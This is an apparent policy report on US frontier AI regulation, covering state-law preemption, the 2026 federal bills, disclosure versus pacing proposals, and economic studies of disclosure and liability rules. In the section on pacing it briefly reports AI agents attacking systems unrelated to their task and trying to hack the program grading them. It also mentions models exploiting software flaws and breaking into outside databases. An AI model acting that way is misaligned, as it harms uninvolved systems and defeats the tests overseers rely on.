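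Complying with fifty overlapping regimes also costs less than fifty times as much as complying with one. If a safety report costs $1 million for the first state and each of nine more states requires $50,000 of changes, the total for ten states is $1.45 million, not $10 million. Costs rise much faster when laws conflict and no single product can satisfy them all. A count of bills doesn't show how often that happens, and most bills never become law.

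If the patchwork of state laws is costly, that supports having one national rule, whether strict or lenient. Trump asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which combines a demand for a single rule with a demand for a light one. A strict federal statute that replaced state laws would end the patchwork just as well, though few defenders of speed would welcome it.

### Courts and existing law

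Fraud remains a crime when the fraudster uses AI, and an employer who discriminates through software still breaks civil rights law. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) therefore advises Congress to regulate only where existing laws have demonstrably fallen short. Perault and Ramaswamy would have states punish harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the regulation of model development to Congress. This approach has the advantage of penalizing companies only for harmful conduct.

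The Trump administration took a similar approach in March 2026, when it sent Congress a framework for national legislation. McGarry (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, praised it as an alternative to a policy "myopically obsessed with safety". In the framework, the administration opposes a new federal AI regulator and leaves oversight to the agencies that already supervise each industry. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, defends this by arguing that AI's risks depend on how it is used.

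Damages work badly when the harm could exceed what a company can pay. A firm with $200 million in assets that causes $1 billion of damage can lose only a fifth of that amount, so it has too little reason to prevent the accident. The June draft concentrates on harms of about this size, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Victims would also have to prove what went wrong.

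Relying on the courts also fits poorly with the other arguments. State law governs most American injury claims, so a company that answers only to the courts still faces fifty sets of rules. Anyone who proposes lawsuits as the alternative to regulation has to accept that companies will sometimes lose them, yet Thierer counts "liability threats" among the burdens that state proposals place on innovators.

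### Institutions that protect the innovator

Permissionless innovation needs strong institutions. Property rights let investors keep what a risky product earns, courts enforce a small firm's contract with a large one, and free inquiry lets researchers publish results that embarrass officials or employers. In his January 2025 order, Trump attributed American leadership partly to free markets and "world-class research institutions". Perault and Ramaswamy want federal judges to protect developers from state legislatures. None of them would be satisfied with a government that passed no AI laws but could seize a company at will.

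Both sides want a state bound by law. Defenders of speed give priority to institutions that protect people's freedom to act and that settle claims afterwards. Their opponents also want companies and officials to explain themselves before they act.

By that standard, parts of the December order should trouble people who want to put speed first. Trump told the Commerce Secretary to list "onerous" state laws but didn't define "onerous", and he told agencies to consider withholding grants from states that pass or enforce such laws. An investor who values predictable rules could want very few AI laws and still dislike giving officials so much discretion.

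### The fight over preemption

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, their main tax and spending bill, and the House passed it. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, as Trahan recounts. The Action Plan that July was milder in tone. The administration said it would steer AI funding away from states with burdensome rules but would not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*.

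Republicans tried again in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trahan says the White House then failed to get a ban into a defence bill.

Trump acted without Congress in December. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so he relied on lawsuits, money and federal agencies. He gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States on the Commerce Department's list would lose some federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state ones. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

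Latham & Watkins lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*, predicted legal hurdles that left the order's full effect uncertain. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that has opposed each federal move since, maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order did not deter many legislators, and six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

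In June 2026, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but they could still have regulated how people use AI. In return, large developers would have faced federal safety duties and penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data.

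Safety groups objected to the draft's restrictions on state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The three-year limit partly addresses his complaint, because states would regain their power unless Congress acted again, but many generations of frontier models would come out in that time.

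In July the sponsors removed the frontier provisions from the draft and introduced them as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The new bill still sought uniform national standards instead of a patchwork.

The elections of 3 November strengthened those who want more rules. Democrats won both chambers, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027, with narrower preemption and compulsory testing and approval for the most powerful models. Trahan is already revising her bill and now wants independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories and a federal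 power to pause models whose developers fail to control catastrophic risks.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. Defenders of speed could cite the fall as a forecast of what regulation will cost. But voters also approved more than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, which may have contributed to the fall. Share prices also reflect expected profits, which can drop without any loss of innovation.

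Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes. Early counts gave Democrats up to 56 Senate seats and 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto if every member voted. Londono thinks the veto could lead to a lighter law that both sides could accept. Trump could also use it to insist on preemption as a condition of signing.

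## The case for disclosure alone, and the case for a slower frontier

Supporters of open institutions and defenders of speed disagree about how rules affect innovation, but both are fairly sure of their answer. Others think legislators know too little to choose between strict and light rules. They want government to require disclosure now and add heavier duties only if the disclosures justify them. Still others think frontier AI is moving too fast, so a rule that slows it may be beneficial.

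### Disclosure as a way to collect evidence

California produced the fullest case for starting with disclosure. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and asked three scholars to advise the state on governing generative AI. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The report sets out principles for writing AI legislation but takes no side on any particular bill.

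The group's argument starts from a shortage of information. Developers know how they gathered their data, how they secure their models and what they test before release, but the industry has no settled practice of publishing any of it. Legislators therefore have to make decisions without this information, but waiting for proof of harm is also risky because some harms could be irreversible and early choices about a technology are hard to undo. The group recommends "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce information to improve later rules.

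Bommasani and colleagues would also let legislators act on evidence from simulations, attempts to make models misbehave, and the history of other industries, without waiting for people to be harmed. AI has no science of testing as rigorous as the randomised trials that medical regulators can rely on.

Under this approach, called "trust but verify", the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to publish what they do. It then checks their statements against information they do not control. The law protects employees who report dangers and outside researchers who test models, and anyone harmed after a release can report it to a central system. If 40 hospitals reported that a model was recommending the wrong doses for children, an agency that already supervises medical products might be able to act under its existing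 powers. If no agency had the power to act, legislators would know there was a gap in the law.

California passed a frontier AI law along these lines, SB 53, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, says the law addresses an "evidence dilemma," in which governments risk locking in bad policy if they act early and leaving people exposed if they act late. Some evidence has since emerged, as models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. *Trust but Verify* says that even with SB 53, California still needs better independent evaluation, fuller incident reports and a response to AI that automates AI research.

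John Bailey makes a similar case from the political right in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A law that names a particular test may be out of date within a year, while one that requires a company to publish its current tests and keep to them stays relevant as testing improves.

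Disclosure laws are also easier to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Such a law places little burden on careful companies and changes little about what they do. It matters more for a careless company, or for a careful one tempted to drop a promise when a rival pulls ahead.

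Starting with disclosure would also give officials practice they need. *Radical Optionality*, a set of proposals for governments preparing for transformative AI, recommends reporting duties and information-gathering powers as early steps, so that agencies learn to collect and analyse sensitive material before they have to do it in a crisis. Thierer's "learning period" would teach officials more if it included reporting duties.

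But collecting evidence does not settle how much is enough to justify strict rules. Suppose developers report 30 serious incidents in two years and nobody dies. Supporters of strict rules will treat the incidents as 30 warnings, while opponents will point out that nobody died. If developers reported no incidents, the models might be safe or the reporting might be poor. Legislators could reduce this problem by stating in advance which findings would lead to which duties.

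### Disclosure without power to act

If a law requires only disclosure, a developer could report that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, release the model anyway, and still comply with the law.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the safety group that Brad Carson leads, objects on this ground. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for government to provide independent testing at first, because no independent private market for it exists yet. Even after one develops, ARI wants officials to keep the authority to act when private testers fail. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) similarly complains that only reputation and public scrutiny push companies to keep their word under the voluntary federal framework for assessing models. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* recommends certified outside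 auditors and serious civil and criminal penalties.

Publication can change a company's conduct even when no official has the power to intervene. Customers may cancel contracts, insurers may raise premiums, and an injured person's lawyer may use the company's own safety document in court. These pressures take months to work, and several of them begin only after someone is hurt. They also have little effect on how a company handles a model that it uses internally and never sells. The objection to disclosure alone is therefore strong for catastrophic risks and much weaker for everyday faults, which buyers can punish and companies can repair.

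The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, would combine disclosure with a power to intervene. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), developers would report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and the Secretary could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under a bill drafted by the frontier developer Anthropic, the department would instead need a court order to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*).

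A judge deciding whether to suspend a model would give the company a hearing and an independent decision, which a minister acting alone would not, but there may not be time for a hearing if the danger is imminent. Both would depend on disclosure, because neither can suspend a model over a danger they don't know about.

The pace of AI makes it riskier to begin with disclosure and leave powers for later. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei describes political institutions as slow and notes that AI models, which could hardly program four years earlier, now write most of the code at leading AI companies. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has a stake in the rules, but few legislatures could collect two years of disclosures and pass a second law before several more generations of models appeared.

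### Resilience and institutional reform

Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, has since joined two Princeton computer scientists in arguing that governments should pay more attention to what happens after a model's release. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will change slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. Kapoor and Narayanan developed that view in an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

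Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, including critics of the industry who see slowing AI's progress as the main way to keep society safe. They also criticise those who treat today's professions and procedures as fixed and want technology to fit around them. In medicine, their main example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. Some people conclude from this that AI will change little, but Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by allowing more testing in computer simulations.

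They base their approach to risk on the expectation that highly capable models will stay widely available. If so, a government cannot rely on a few developers to keep dangerous abilities out of reach, and society has to be able to absorb attacks and mistakes. They call this capacity resilience and consider it the most neglected defence. For example, a hospital that can restore its records within an hour has some protection against an attacker using any model, including one that no domestic law covers.

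Resilience suits both defenders of speed and supporters of open institutions, because it protects people without delaying any model. But it requires public money and competent agencies, and if institutions change as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues believe, they may not become resilient in time. A backup system would also do nothing against an engineered virus. The group keeps safety work on the models themselves as one part of a broad set of defences, and does not present resilience as a replacement for it.

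### The case for pacing

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the defences need more time. He published it two months after laboratory staff released a statement on pacing in July 2026. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, because researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

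Two developments persuaded Amodei. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The swarm did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar one could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked machines, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. The incident shows that agents can attack targets nobody gave them, but not that they could do so on that scale.

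He proposed three steps:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this needs government support because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
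3. Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI backed the proposal, while David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, was dismissive of it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace the frontier.

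At the end of November, with Democrats about to take over Congress, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. He still opposes a halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Three of his principles build on disclosure. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.

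Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the testing principle includes a power to block both commercial releases and internal use. Amodei wants officials to follow a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He would let states go further in most areas, and would not let companies use compliance with the statute as a defense against lawsuits. His plan is therefore much stricter than disclosure alone, and it relies on due process to restrain the officials who enforce it.

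The other two principles deal with speed. One would moderate the pace of AI progress across the industry. The other would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps by requiring a company to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed training its next model from November to January.

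A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory takes eight months to build a model, and each model halves the time needed for the next. Four models would take:

8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 months

If each of the first three had to wait two months before working on its successor, the four would take:

8 + (2 + 4) + (2 + 2) + (2 + 1) = 21 months

The wait makes the second model take 50% longer and the fourth take three times as long. The real delay would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

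### Objections to pacing

Competing AI companies have reasons to ask for shared limits. A leading company that slows down alone loses ground, but a rule that slows everyone helps it keep its lead. Costly tests may also keep new rivals out. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares proposals from five large developers and finds many urgent calls for regulation but no clear rules. It also notes resistance from competitors, advocates and governments. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI published its blueprint for federal law in the week that its chief executive met congressional leaders.

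Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, tells AI leaders to look for solutions within their companies before turning to politicians. Amodei replies that voluntary restraint is not enough, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 it wants for everyone fits his explanation and a self-interested one equally well. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which is weak evidence that investors did not expect the plan to hurt it.

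A selfish motive would not make the rule a bad one, but it matters who writes the details because, as Neely warns, companies that draft their own rules tend to set standards they can meet. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's safety standards are inadequate, and that its strategy of leading by example also draws other companies into the race.

The details will be hard to write. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) asks whether a company breaks a ban on self-improvement when a coding agent tidies up its training software, or when an agent runs experiments and picks the best result. Requiring a wait before a new model is used for any research avoids some of this difficulty, but someone still has to decide which models are capable enough for the rule to apply.

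Foreign rivals may not slow down. In the example above, a foreign laboratory that started six months later and never waited would finish its fourth model at the same time as the American one. Six months is within the range of recent estimates of the American lead over China. Amodei would protect that lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off China's remote access to data centres, and stopping its companies from stealing models or training their own on American models' answers. So pacing preserves the lead only if these controls slow China about as much as the rule slows the United States.

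In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people use AI within a country, but much harder to regulate development at a global frontier. A treaty would help, though Brookings thinks international agreements are years away. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting incidents, but China may see little reason to accept limits from a country that is also trying to deny it chips.

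Slower progress also delays the benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a year's delay leads to 100,000 deaths because treatments arrive late, but also lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people. The delay would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it cut that risk by one percentage point. Nobody can measure such a small change in so uncertain a risk, so people who agree about the benefits can still disagree about the delay. If clinical trials hold up new medicines more than discovery does, as the example from Kapoor and colleagues suggests, a slower frontier would lead to fewer deaths than assumed here.

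### Where the four positions part

The people who favour open institutions, speed, disclosure first or a slower frontier weigh safety and growth differently. They also disagree about six matters on which evidence can help:

- **What disclosure does to innovators.** It could expose flaws early, or take engineers away from fixing them. Bailey considers disclosure a good start, and Amodei wants far more.
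- **What compliance costs.** Most of the dispute is about start-ups and whether exemptions can spare them. For those who want a slower frontier, some delay is the purpose of the rule.
- **Whether trust brings adoption.** Canada's strategy assumes that it does. Kapoor and colleagues expect slow organisational change to hold adoption back, which trust alone would not cure.
- **Whether procedure slows the state.** Notice, reasons and appeals take officials' time, but they may also catch mistakes that would take longer to undo. A power to block dangerous models raises the same problem in an emergency.
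- **Whether limits on state power protect firms.** Courts and published rules do little for a company if officials can put pressure on it informally or if a ruling comes too late.
- **Whether democracies lead because of their institutions.** If institutions explain the American lead in AI, weakening them to gain speed could cost the country its advantage. If money and chips explain it, the risk is smaller.

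## What disclosure and liability rules did to innovation in other industries

AI disclosure laws are too new for anyone to measure their long-run effect on innovation, but economists have studied older rules in other industries by comparing firms or inventions covered by a rule with similar ones that were not. These rules made inventors publish their patent applications earlier, made companies publish their accounts, let patients sue suppliers, or placed extra duties on firms above a certain size. These industries differ from AI in important ways, so the reasons behind each result matter as much as the numbers.

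### Shared knowledge and lost reward

A duty to disclose can both help and hurt innovation. Suppose two companies each plan to spend $10 million on the same problem. If one solves it and has to publish early, its rival can drop the duplicate project and spend the money on something else, or start from the published solution and improve it.

The rival can also copy the solution. Suppose the company's project costs $10 million and has an even chance of bringing in $30 million, so its expected revenue is $15 million. If copying halves the revenue from success, the expected revenue falls to $7.5 million, and the company won't start the project, which leaves the rival with nothing to learn from.

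*Regulation and Innovation* (Lev-Aretz and Strandburg, 2020) calls this problem a failure of "appropriability", meaning that inventors cannot keep enough of the benefit to cover their costs. Patent law addresses it by giving inventors an exclusive right to their invention for a limited time in exchange for publishing it. Most other disclosure rules offer nothing similar in return.

### Patent applications made public sooner

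Before 2000, inventors could keep an American patent application secret until the patent was granted, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the patent office to publish most new applications 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose early publication, which they thought would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

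Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested this by comparing American patents with their European "twins", which cover the same inventions. Since 1977, the European Patent Office had published applications after 18 months. The economists took 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003 that had a European twin and counted how often later patents cited each version, a common measure of how knowledge spreads. Because both versions describe the same invention, a change in the quality of inventions after 2000 should have affected both counts.

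After the law took effect, American patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years, relative to their twins. Their early citations also arrived 25% to 29% sooner. Over the first three years, however, the American patents received fewer citations than expected from the comparison.

The effect depended on how hard the information had been to find. It was larger for inventions with an equivalent application in Japanese, which few foreign inventors could read, and almost disappeared for applications filed under an international treaty that already put them all in one searchable collection.

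Hegde and colleagues also found signs of less duplicated work. Very similar patents became less alike, while distant but related ones became more alike, which suggests that inventors were avoiding each other's projects and borrowing from more distant work. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. The evidence on duplication is weaker than the evidence on citations because one alternative measure, based on the text of the patents, did not show very similar patents becoming less alike.

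The study also looked at whether copying had discouraged research. Research spending rose by 4% for each extra 16 months or so of secrecy that firms lost, whereas it should have fallen if copying was a serious threat. The firms that lost the most secrecy were those in fields with slow patent decisions. Hegde and colleagues compare the increase with the effect of raising the American tax credit for research from 20% to 26%. These firms seem to have gained more from reading other people's applications than they lost by having their own disclosed.

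Publishing early can also help the inventor directly. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that after the law took effect, biomedical inventors licensed their inventions about ten months sooner, and many deals came shortly after publication.

But the inventors gave up less than the word "disclosure" suggests. They could still obtain a patent, and could then claim royalties from anyone who had used the invention between publication and grant. They could also opt out of disclosure if they gave up patent protection abroad, and about 8% did. The research spending figures cover only publicly listed companies, which tend to be large. The change in timing was also modest. Hegde and colleagues estimated it at about a year and a half in the version they published in 2023, and at two years in their draft.

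### Company accounts made public

Forced publication had a much worse effect on disclosing firms when it came without an exclusive right. European Union law requires limited-liability companies to publish their accounts, but lets governments exempt smaller private firms from most of the requirement. Exempt firms typically publish a short balance sheet, while covered firms add details such as their income, strategy and research activities. Exempt firms must still prepare full accounts for their shareholders, so the rule changes what competitors can see but has little effect on paperwork.

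Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, used the fact that each country sets its own size limits for the exemption. A limit of 50 employees covers many firms in an industry that needs many workers and few in one that relies on machines. They calculated what share of each industry a country's limits would cover if firm sizes were the same across Europe. Using actual firm sizes could have made the rule look good simply because successful innovators grow past the limit. They then compared industries across up to 26 countries from 2000 to 2018, using a confidential official survey of innovation.

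When a rule covered an extra 10% of an industry's firms, the share of firms that innovated fell by 1.8 percentage points. The average share was 38%. An extra 10% is about the difference in coverage between German and Belgian chemical manufacturing. The average firm's spending on innovation fell by 16%, but the industry's total spending did not fall. Many small firms cut back or stopped, and a few mostly large ones spent more.

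Firms also gained from reading each other's accounts. After separating out this benefit, Breuer and colleagues found that requiring a firm's own industry to publish caused a direct loss of 2.3 points. Firms did less original development but imitated others as much as before.

Competitors can learn from a company's accounts where the profits are, though not how to make the products. In a survey of European private firms that Breuer and colleagues cite, 48% said they had downloaded a competitor's accounts. A small company that earns a high margin on an obscure product has good reason to keep that margin private.

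Germany provides a second test because it barely enforced the rule until 2007. Between 5% and 10% of limited-liability companies complied before the government introduced fines and a central register, and more than 90% did afterwards. More than 900,000 companies' accounts became public for the first time. Because the rule applied only to limited-liability firms, Breuer and colleagues compared local industries where most firms had limited liability with those where few did. Innovation spending fell in the more affected local industries from 2008 and remained lower until at least 2013. The fall was concentrated in local markets with very few firms, where a company had profits to protect and few others nearby to learn from. The financial crisis came at the same time, but the economists checked that tighter credit did not explain the result.

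The main survey counts anything new to the firm as an innovation, even if a competitor already sells it. The study also misses any knowledge that spread to other industries or countries.

The patent and accounting studies conflict less than they appear to, because large companies in Europe increased their spending on innovation and the American research figures cover mostly large companies. Small firms may have lost in both cases, but the American figures include too few of them to tell.

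### Jaw implants and the price of plastic

Liability can change innovation even when the company being sued has done nothing wrong. In June 1990, Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its implants broke apart inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant.

Patients with jaw implants filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. The company won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Its total revenue from jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, including heart valves, and several other large suppliers also left the market.

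Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, explain these decisions with a simple model. A supplier sells a material to implant makers at price *p*, and each unit brings an expected legal cost of *l*. The makers' willingness to pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a share 1 − *p* of them buy. If the material costs nothing to produce, the supplier's profit from implants is:

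(*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*)

The supplier's most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2, where *l* is the expected legal cost. With no legal risk, the supplier charges 0.5 and half the makers buy. If the expected legal cost is 0.6, the price rises to 0.8 and a fifth of them buy. Once the cost reaches 1, no price would both cover it and attract a buyer, so the supplier leaves.

If a supplier's other markets are 99 times as large as the implant market, it gives up only 1% of its profit by leaving and has almost as much reason as before to develop new materials. The model therefore predicts that innovation will fall among implant makers and continue among plastics companies.

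Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants because the failure of those products might have discouraged inventors. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. The decline affected small and large companies, and minor inventions as well as the most cited ones. It was steeper for American companies than for foreign ones, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. Patenting in the plastics used for implants did not fall, even at DuPont.

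Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers from these lawsuits if they did not help design or make the implant and their material was not defective. Four or five years later, implant patenting had returned to its old level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence that the Act caused the recovery, because implant makers had also found new materials and offered suppliers better insurance. Patenting did not rise above its old level afterwards, which suggests the missing inventions were lost, not just delayed.

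When liability led companies to introduce fewer medical devices, patients, hospitals and manufacturers lost at least $4.1 billion a year, by one estimate. That figure does not fully count the injuries patients avoided because there were fewer new devices, so it is not the net cost of liability.

Higher liability does not always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo knew of only two earlier statistical studies of the question, and both found that more liability went with more innovation on average. One of them, their own, found that companies patented fewer medical devices after states made it harder to sue doctors. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less reason to pay for safer equipment.

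### Lawsuits against the manufacturer

The effect was also milder when patients sued the company that designed the product. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major group of lawsuits, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same product category. The litigation lasted about seven years on average. Applications from other companies in the category also fell, but by less.

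The slowdown did not spread to other kinds of device, and it ended soon after the lawsuits did. The companies kept patenting at their usual rate, and the devices they introduced during and after the litigation were safer than earlier ones. A manufacturer can redesign a dangerous product, but a supplier like DuPont could protect itself only by raising its price, demanding guarantees or leaving the market. The effect of liability on innovation therefore depends heavily on whom the law holds accountable.

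The study also shows how transparency affects accountability. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, normally publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions. Between 1999 and 2019, it put some reports, covering 100 device categories, in a separate database that it never disclosed. Galasso and Luo found that the availability of public reports substantially affected whether patients sued.

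Prior approval can also replace lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval under the FDA's strictest procedure protects a medical device from claims under state law, and litigation over such devices then fell. Amodei's proposed federal rules would not give AI companies similar protection. The device evidence suggests that his approach would delay some products but keep pressure on companies to make them safer.

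### French firms that stop at 49 workers

Legislators often exempt small firms from a rule to spare them its fixed costs, but an exemption gives firms near the size limit a reason not to grow. A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. France has an unusually large number of firms just below that size.

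Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that French firms with just under 50 employees are also less likely to innovate, a dip they call an "innovation valley". Such firms might differ from others for unrelated reasons, so the economists tested how firms respond when foreign demand for their exports rises. Firms usually innovate more when this happens, but those with just under 50 employees responded much less.

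The economists then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. These estimates are less certain than the dip because they depend on the model's assumptions about how firms grow and replace one another.

Aghion and colleagues found that the harm was limited to incremental inventions. A small improvement may take a firm just over the limit, where it bears the new costs and gains little, but a radical invention can take it far past the limit, so the firm pursues it anyway. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. They also cite a study of multinational companies by Griffith and Macartney, which found that strict job protection reduced radical innovation and did not affect incremental innovation.

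The $500 million annual revenue threshold in the June 2026 draft of the federal AI bill could have a similar effect. If compliance cost $5 million a year, a developer with $490 million in revenue would not launch a product that took it over the threshold but added only $2 million in profit, though it would still launch one that added $100 million. Few AI developers are near the threshold, so the total loss would probably be small.

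A threshold based on computation instead tempts developers to stop training just below the limit and look for other ways to improve the model. If those methods worked well, the public might get a very capable model that the law did not cover.

### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde proposed in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that offset part or all of the cost of complying. This idea is known as the Porter hypothesis.

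Lev-Aretz and Strandburg distinguish a weak claim, that rules often cause companies to innovate, from a strong claim, that the benefits to the company often exceed its costs. Suppose a factory must spend $10 million to reduce its pollution, and its engineers invent a process that also saves $4 million of fuel. This supports only the weak claim, because the strong claim would require savings of more than $10 million.

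The strong form is harder to believe, because a company that could save so much money has a reason to save it without a law. But managers may not know the savings exist, and a rule can force them to look.

According to Lev-Aretz and Strandburg, a 2013 review by Stefan Ambec and colleagues found consistent support for the weak form and less clear results for the strong one. Older studies tended to contradict the strong form, while several newer ones supported it, some after allowing for delayed effects. Abiri notes that a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

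Support for the weak form does not show that total innovation increases, because engineers who design a filter cannot spend the same hours on a better product. An early study by Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that environmental standards increased companies' research spending but did not necessarily produce more successful patent applications. Abiri's claim that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" goes further than this evidence. Both electric-car makers also benefited from subsidies and cheaper batteries.

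The hypothesis applies only to well-designed rules. Porter himself had called in 1990 for a "systematic overhaul" of American product liability law, which he considered so extreme and uncertain that it slowed innovation. Richard Stewart, a legal scholar, had listed four ways rules hold innovation back: they rule out some technical options, require spending, leave companies unsure whether a product will pass, and make them wait. A duty to publish safety tests requires some spending but need not have the other three effects, while a licence that regulators grant under vague standards could have all four.

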